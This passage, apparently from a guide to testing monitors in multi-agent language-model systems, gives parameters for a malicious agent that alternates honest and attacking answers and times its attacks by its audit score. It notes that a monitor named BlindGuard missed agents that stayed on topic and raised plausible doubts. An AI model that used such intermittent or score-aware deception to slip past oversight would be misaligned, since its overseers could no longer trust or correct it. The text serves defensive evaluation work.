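| Knowledge of each component | Knows the combining rule and penalty factor, but not the audit or the other agents' prompts |
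| Switching rule | Fixed cycle of five honest answers and one attack |
| Attack fraction | 20 of 120 answers, or 16.7% |
| Period | Six questions |
| Length of run | 120 questions, or 20 cycles, repeated five times |
| Audit error rates | Misses 20% of attacks and flags 2% of honest answers |
| Number of attackers | One of five agents; the defence does not know the number |
| Results over time | Attacks, successes, harm, removals and returns in each block of 30 questions, for honest and malicious agents |

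The audit error rates should be measured on the same kinds of messages as the test, because an average over easier messages would hide errors on harder ones. For example, Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard could miss malicious agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, and could flag honest agents that reasoned in an unusual format.

Some switching rules have no fixed period. For random switching, a paper can report the distribution of honest and malicious phases. For a score-dependent attacker, it can report the scores at which the agent stops and resumes attacking. In either case, the run should cover several cycles and last longer than the defence's memory of past behaviour.
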